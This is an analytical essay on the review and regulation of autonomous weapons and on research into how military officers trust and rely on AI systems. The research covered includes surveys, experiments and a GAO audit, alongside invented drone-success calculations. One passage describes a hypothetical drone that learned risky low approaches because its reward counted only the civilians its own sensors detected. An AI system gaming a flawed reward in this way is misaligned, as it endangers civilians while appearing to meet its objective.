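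States have not settled when a modified weapon needs a new review. The December draft used the phrase "significant impact". By September, states were debating "substantial", and Britain preferred "material" because weapons lawyers know it better. An engineer cannot tell from any of these words whether a particular retraining counts. An army could make the standard more precise by, for instance, requiring a new review whenever an update makes the weapon strike in a stored test case where it previously held fire.

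### The November conference

The Review Conference of 16–21 November 2026 left most of this open. Its new mandate gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Most states wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Any one country can block an agreement because decisions need consensus (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

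None of these laws, policies or drafts requires a weapon to be deterministic. Article 36 concerns lawful use, Directive 3000.09 relies on testing and approval, the Red Cross wants predictable effects, and the experts' drafts limit what a weapon may change by itself. A frozen network could satisfy them all if tests covered the conditions of use. A fully deterministic mine might still lack the predictable effects the Red Cross wants. Continual learning in the field is hardest to reconcile with them, because the directive calls for fresh testing when learning changes a system and the December draft would restrict changes to the mission. The July draft's call for explainability would have favoured weapons that follow readable rules, although states could have argued over how much explanation was enough.

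### Ten Pentagon projects

A review on paper does not guarantee that anyone follows it. On 14 October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon projects that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects. The GAO surveyed ten officials, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the results:

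| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said that project requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Posts filled in the division that helps teach the tenets, as of February | 3 of 10 |

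The tenets come from a 2021 memo that calls for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. The GAO's Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that a memo is weaker than a department instruction. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the memo, and some projects were at an early stage.

The first number is less worrying than it seems, since reviews exist to find risks, and a team that found none might not have looked. The third is more serious, because an army learns that real missions differ from its tests by monitoring systems after deployment, not from the tests alone. But ten projects are a small sample, and not all of them are weapons. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, three in ten would be compatible with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of all the projects.

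The GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the duties and meeting schedules of the office that oversees AI, and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had made neither change by 22 October. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in January that moving too slowly on military AI was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The GAO also reported that the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the vacant posts, so the staffing recommendation may have little effect.

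### Bringing reviewers in earlier

Wood and Hamilton think reviews can become faster without becoming weaker. A review often begins when a weapon is nearly ready. If the reviewers then find a defect, the company may have to redo every version built on it. Wood and Hamilton would place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, where they could comment on designs while changes are still easy to make. The same evidence could then serve the law-of-war review, the senior review under Directive 3000.09 and the tests.

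An adviser might have noticed, for example, that the launcher-hunting drone's reward counted only the civilians its own sensors detected. Mentioning this to an engineer in the first month could have prevented the low approaches that later appeared in training. They would have been much harder to discover at the final review, after hundreds of versions had learned the same behavior.

The proposal is sensible, but its advisers would give input only when a company asked for it, and companies with something to hide would be the least likely to ask. An adviser who has spent two years helping to design a weapon may also find it hard to reject. The army could reduce that problem by having someone from outside the project make the final decision and independent testers choose the trials.

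Wood and Hamilton accept that their plan will not solve the whole problem and that machine learning makes rapid testing hard whatever the bureaucracy does. Early advice can reduce the number of bad versions that reach the testers, but not the number of trials a good version needs. Each retrained drone would still need 3,000 trials without a failure to support an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate.

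## What makes commanders trust and use a system

A drone can pass 3,000 trials and a legal review and still go unused if commanders choose not to launch it. Supporters of rule-bound weapons often expect commanders to use systems they can understand, while supporters of adaptive weapons expect them to use systems that work. Experiments with officers and cadets test parts of both ideas, but most of them concern software that advises people, not weapons that fire on their own.

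### Trust, approval and reliance

Researchers use the word trust for at least three things they measure. *Stated trust* is how far people say they trust a system. *Approval* is a decision to let a force adopt or deploy it. *Reliance* is what people do when they have a choice, such as whether to launch a drone or send a piloted aircraft. A colonel may approve a drone that she would not want protecting her own helicopters. A captain who says he distrusts the drone may still launch it because he has nothing else.

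Trust is *calibrated* when people rely on a system as much as its reliability in the conditions of use justifies. *Automation bias* is relying on a system more than its performance justifies. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a system's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the system is more reliable.

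Someone using an advisory system can show automation bias or algorithm aversion every time it gives advice. If a drone loses its radio link, the commander can make these mistakes mainly before launch. The commander might send the drone over farmland because it did well in the desert, which would be automation bias, or might show algorithm aversion by holding it back from a mission it would have handled better than a pilot.

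### What senior officers rated highly

In October 2023, Lushenko, a researcher at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College, and he reports the results in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). The American military draws many of its future generals and admirals from these schools. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which describes an invented product by several attributes and varies them all at random so that researchers can estimate how much each one matters.

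The officers imagined the US Army adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of it from "strong distrust" to "strong trust", and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The versions differed in nine attributes: platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology.

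According to Lushenko's earlier account for West Point's Modern War Institute, nearly a hundred officers gave usable answers, which produced more than 800 ratings. These are the main effects:

| Change in the imagined technology | Effect on trust | Mean trust after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Precision rises from moderate to maximum | +0.11 | 0.70 |
| Full autonomy replaces shared human and machine control | −0.09 | 0.59 |
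| Intelligence collection replaces strikes | +0.07 | 0.68 |
| Contribution to the mission rises from medium to high | +0.05 | 0.67 |
| International regulation replaces no regulation | +0.09 | 0.67 |
| Civilian casualties rise from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 | 0.47 |

On the original five-point scale, going from moderate to maximum precision changed trust by a little under half a point, and the change in civilian casualties changed it by about one and a quarter points. Mean trust at moderate precision was 0.59, above the middle of the scale. The platform and the other countries using the technology made no clear difference to trust. Trust was almost the same under regulation by the United States alone as under international regulation, at 0.66.

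These results offer some encouragement to supporters of adaptive weapons. The officers trusted technology more when it was more precise, did more for the mission and harmed fewer civilians, all of which these supporters promise. Maximum precision even raised trust slightly more than full autonomy lowered it. But one cannot simply add the two effects for a weapon, because the officers objected more strongly to full autonomy when the purpose was a strike. One officer wrote that he or she would want accuracy above 95 per cent from strike systems with no human to hold accountable.

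Lushenko did not vary whether people could audit the technology, or whether it followed written rules or learned behaviour. The penalty for full autonomy applies equally to both versions of the launcher-hunting drone, since neither needs a person once it is in the air. The preference for regulation is closer to a preference for auditability, but a regulator can oversee an opaque weapon by testing it. The experiment therefore shows that officers care about performance and control, but not how much performance they would give up for readable rules.

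The survey also measured how people under no pressure rated imagined technology. Lushenko acknowledges that it did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis, and that some of the random combinations seemed unrealistic. He presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the scenario described an army using technology in a war, so the results are probably at least as relevant to the battlefield. A drop of 0.09 in average trust does not mean commanders would refuse nine more launches in every hundred.

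### Approval without trust

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes another survey of officers at the same two colleges that month. Lushenko randomly assigned officers to read about AI used for either battlefield tactics or strategy, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a version that specified neither. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

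Trust was lowest for strategic decisions under machine oversight, at 18.8 per cent below the fifth group's level, compared with 10.5 per cent below under human oversight. But officers supported battlefield technology under machine oversight, the category closest to an autonomous weapon, significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they would not choose themselves, because their leaders believe faster targeting will win wars.

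Officers may have less troubling reasons for supporting the purchase of a weapon they do not trust. They may want to test it, or think it unreliable but better than having nothing to stop a mass of enemy drones. The survey does not show which reasons mattered most, but it does show that an army cannot treat a purchase, or an officer's signature, as proof that the people using a weapon trust it.

Fear of falling behind other countries may make officers trust AI more, but the evidence is mixed. In the same survey, officers who thought other countries' use of AI compelled the United States to adopt it tended to trust the technology more. In the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia had adopted a technology did not raise their trust in it. The experiment is better evidence of how a rival's adoption affects trust because it varied that fact at random, whereas survey respondents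 with different beliefs may also have differed in other ways.

Need can also lead a country to accept a risky system. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that states are more likely to accept risky automation in their nuclear forces when they fear that an enemy's first strike would leave them unable to retaliate. Their argument is theoretical, but a commander who expects to lose the helicopters unless they use a drone faces a smaller version of the same choice.

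Age and experience may also matter. In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the conjoint experiment with nearly 500 officer cadets at universities across the United States. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Lieutenants could therefore want to launch a drone that their colonels would not, even when both have read the same test report.

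### Troops under fire and remote drones

Distrust of unmanned aircraft predates the current argument about learned behaviour. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. According to Modern War Institute's summary, these troops preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Macdonald and Schneider called this the "warm fuzzy" problem in a 2017 article. Some drone operators disputed the findings.

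Human pilots flew these drones remotely, so the troops' preference cannot have come from worry about an opaque network choosing the targets. More readable software would not have removed it. Perhaps the troops believed that a pilot overhead understood the danger better or would take more risks for them. If the same feeling applies to autonomous weapons, commanders may hesitate to use even a drone with four simple rules when their own soldiers are in trouble.

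The result also suggests that trust depends on the mission as well as the system. A commander might send the drone to look for launchers on a quiet night but insist on a pilot when a platoon is surrounded 400 metres from the target. That preference is sensible if the drone is more likely than the pilot to hit friendly troops, but it puts the platoon in more danger if the drone is more accurate.

### Strike decisions by Israeli personnel

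*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to a real decision to use force. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published it in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They built a detailed replica of an AI system that recommends targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security expert Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

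In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), one of the researchers reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The researchers found no automation bias, although many lawyers and ethicists had assumed that people would approve whatever the machine recommended.

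When participants got more detailed information, the difference between human and AI recommendations disappeared. According to the abstract, these "explainable AI" features also made people consider the software's recommendations more thoughtfully. This is the best experimental support for the idea that military people will use a system more readily if they can see some of its reasons.

This evidence is weaker support for rule-bound weapons, because the researchers gave people more information about recommendations but did not compare written rules with learned behaviour. An adaptive system could also supply such information if engineers built it to.

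Closing the gap also may not be an improvement. If the software was as reliable as the intelligence officers, people who rejected more of its recommendations were making a mistake, and the explanations helped to correct it. If it was less reliable, their caution was reasonable, and the explanations may have led them to abandon it. A convincing explanation can accompany a wrong answer, as in Wood's warning about the husky and the flute. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to count how many of the approved strikes were good and how many were bad, as well as the total.

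Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations. People could behave differently in a real war, and outsiders have trouble finding out how they behave. Early reports from Gaza described operators taking seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an Israeli system. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. They also cite reports that American commanders used Maven, an AI system, extensively in the war against Iran and received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Heavy use of a system shows that people rely on it, but not whether they check its advice or how often they should reject it.

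### Cadets and aircraft silhouettes

Kahn and colleagues could check people's choices against the right answers. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public came from nine countries, and all were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant went through these steps:

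1. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail.
2. They practised five times without time pressure and learned after each attempt whether they were right.
3. In ten further rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft that was partly hidden.
4. In most rounds they then received advice, either from a human analyst or from an AI algorithm. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.
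5. They could keep their first answer or change it.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the public. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for factors such as age and practice scores, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Both comparisons suggest that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

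Their stated trust would not have revealed this. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the public. Beliefs about AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for other factors. An army that relied only on a trust questionnaire would therefore learn little about how its officers behave when the machine is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to chance. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The adjustment for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove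 it. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and many people started using AI chatbots in between.

The figures for algorithm aversion look worse: 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues define it as failing to follow correct AI advice, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to accept good advice. But the count may include people who had no reason to change their answer. The 516 rounds they analysed for the cadets are almost exactly the number one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice:

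236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524

The advice was correct in about half of those 516 rounds, or roughly 258. Cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them, but many of those answers must already have been right. If cadets were right about as often as in practice (77 per cent), their first answer already matched the AI's in about 200 rounds. These totals cannot establish how often cadets rejected good advice that contradicted them, and the true rate may be very different from 44 per cent.

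The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two, changing their answers in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of rounds. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign of calibrated trust, because a record of testing is normally a good reason to rely on a system. In the experiment, however, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the description did not indicate its accuracy, and the cadets had no way of knowing that. Officers who respond to test records will make better decisions if the records are accurate and cover the right conditions, but can be misled otherwise. For example, a certificate based on 300 desert trials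 might persuade a careful officer to launch over farmland when a less attentive one would have ignored the certificate.

The experiment did not test errors of omission, which matter a great deal for weapons. An officer supervising the battery at the port might fail to notice an incoming drone because the software raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found more automation bias when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for weapons, officers who supervise a nearly always accurate system could be the least prepared for its errors.

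### What soldiers say they want to know

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports what over 130 soldiers, mostly American, told US Army researchers about autonomous weapons between December 2023 and September 2024. Some had just finished field exercises and others answered online. Their answers ranged from refusing ever to use such a weapon to letting AI identify and attack targets by itself.

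Many of the soldiers' requests would suit a rule-bound weapon. They wanted a system that could report its condition and explain how it reached its output, and they wanted commanders to be able to stop it in an emergency. But they also worried that autonomous weapons would be inflexible when something unexpected happened, which is the main complaint about fixed rules. They did not have to choose between an understandable system and a flexible one, so their answers do not show which they would give up.

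As evidence, soldiers who might have to make command decisions wanted to use the weapon themselves in many different and difficult situations or, if they could not, to hear from soldiers who had. They also asked for success and failure rates from similar missions, and for tests by third parties with no stake in the result. A manufacturer can meet all of these requests as easily for a frozen network as for a set of rules, but not for a network it retrains every two days.

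The soldiers' numbers should be treated with more caution because they seem inconsistent. In written answers, some demanded at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and others wanted perfect accuracy for civilians and friendly forces. But when the researchers asked 22 soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output, the average answers were between 70 and 80 per cent. If a system is right three times in four when it reports 75 per cent confidence, its accuracy is far below what some soldiers asked for in writing.

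There may be no contradiction, because the second questionnaire covered several stages of an attack, and moving closer to look at something requires less certainty than shooting at it. But the gap shows why a commander needs to know what a score means. A recognition network can give a score of 0.90 to vehicles that it identifies correctly only 70 per cent of the time. An officer could therefore understand the rule-bound drone's 0.90 threshold perfectly and still expect too much of the drone.

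### Predictability against performance

A direct test of the argument would ask commanders to choose between weapons that differed in how predictable they were and how often they succeeded. Some of the closest research involves games, and its results suggest that people do not simply prefer whatever wins.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with different AI partners. In this cooperative card game, players can see one another's cards but not their own, so they depend on each other's hints. The team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than measures of the AI's behaviour, such as how varied its actions were and how well it could play with other AIs. The work had Pentagon funding, but it studied a card game in which no lives were at risk.

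*Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes another game, in which an AI's performance had no significant effect on whether people preferred it. They liked partners that took their intentions into account and left them something useful to do. Such partners did not always reduce the team's score, and contributed as much as those that put their own plans first. If officers are similar, they may prefer a drone that keeps to the commander's plan over one with a slightly higher success rate. That preference would favour rule-bound weapons only if written rules made the drone better at following the plan.

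A useful military experiment would also separate two kinds of adaptive system. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) offers a possible design. It compares a robot that does not learn a person's priorities, one that learns them but keeps pursuing its own, and one that changes its goals to match. Its sample of 12 engineering students is far too small for an army to draw much from. Researchers could run a simulated launcher hunt with several hundred officers, add a system with readable rules to the comparison, give every system a known success rate, and record which ones the officers launched.

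It is hard to say how much readability matters without such an experiment. Montgomery found with Aegis operators that readable rules do not guarantee trust.

### When the weaker drone achieves more

Commanders' reluctance can still matter more than a drone's success rate. Suppose that launchers appear on 100 occasions. The rule-bound drone destroys its target on 60 per cent of missions, and commanders authorise it 90 per cent of the time. The adaptive one succeeds on 80 per cent, but commanders authorise it only 60 per cent of the time. If they refuse at random, the overall success rates are:

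Rule-bound: 0.90 × 0.60 = 54%

Adaptive: 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%

The rule-bound drone achieves more, although it is worse on every mission where both could fly. To draw level, the adaptive drone would need an authorisation rate of

0.54 ÷ 0.80 = 67.5%

These figures are invented, and the surveys and experiments described here do not measure how often commanders would authorise either kind of drone. But the calculation shows why an army should not choose a drone by its test results alone. In this example, the adaptive drone would overtake the rule-bound one if its supporters persuaded commanders to authorise about eight more launches in every hundred.

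The calculation treats every refusal as a failure, which is often wrong. A commander who keeps the drone on the ground may send a piloted aircraft or move the helicopters to another route. If that alternative succeeds with probability *q*, the totals become:

Rule-bound: 0.54 + 0.10*q*

Adaptive: 0.48 + 0.40*q*

The two drones are equal when *q* is 0.20. If the alternative works even half the time, the adaptive drone leads by 68 per cent to 59, with no increase in trust. Low trust therefore hurts mission performance most when the commander has no other good way to carry out the mission.

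### Trust that the drone deserves

Commanders who understand the weapon also refuse it selectively. Suppose that 60 of the 100 occasions resemble the adaptive drone's training and 40 do not. The drone would succeed on 57 of the familiar occasions and 23 of the unfamiliar ones, for a total of 80. It makes one wrongful engagement per 100 missions in familiar conditions and 15 per 100 in unfamiliar ones.

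| How commanders use the adaptive drone | Launches | Successes | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse 40 occasions at random | 60 | 48 | 4.0 |
| Refuse the 40 unfamiliar occasions | 60 | 57 | 0.6 |
| Launch every time | 100 | 80 | 6.6 |

In the first two cases commanders authorise the same number of launches, but those who refuse at the right times get nine more successes and make far fewer mistakes. They also get more successes than the rule-bound drone's 54, although they authorise only 60 per cent of launches. Teaching commanders where the drone fails can therefore improve results more than increasing their trust in it.

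Suppose an impressive demonstration raises those careful commanders' trust so much that they launch every time, although the drone itself has not improved. They gain 23 successes and make six more wrongful engagements, or roughly one for every four extra successes. Before the demonstration they were well within the ceiling used earlier, of 3 wrongful engagements per 100 missions, and now they are at more than twice that limit.

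The same is true of low trust. A commander who refuses to use the weapon even on the 60 familiar occasions gives up 57 successes to avoid less than one wrongful engagement, and may instead send a pilot who would make more mistakes. One officer told Lushenko, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." That is a sensible reason to keep checking a weapon, but refusing to use it whatever the evidence is algorithm aversion.

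Readable rules can help commanders judge when to use a system. They can see that a drone will return if it has no match above 0.90, and plan for that. With an adaptive drone, they have to rely more on records and experience, which therefore need to include its failures. Officers who only see the drone succeed in exercises would not learn when to avoid launching it.

Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best ways to reduce automation bias make people check a system's output for themselves. It also found that some explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Launch rules could therefore require an officer to compare the mission's terrain, weather and likely vehicles with those in the test record, and write down any that are missing, before launch. For the launcher hunt, the officer might find that testers had never flown the drone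 over barns with netting beside them.

Even well-deserved trust can lead to harm. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but seldom requires them, and Shereshevsky points out that armed forces have often held back because they could not find or attack every target. He gives the example of an AI system that generates 50 targets a day, where people might have identified 100 in a year. He and Yuval Shany argue that such systems could greatly increase destruction even if every strike were lawful. Their argument is theoretical and concerns target recommendations rather than autonomous drones. But a force that trusts an accurate drone enough to launch it at every opportunity could kill more civilians than one that uses a less accurate drone sparingly.
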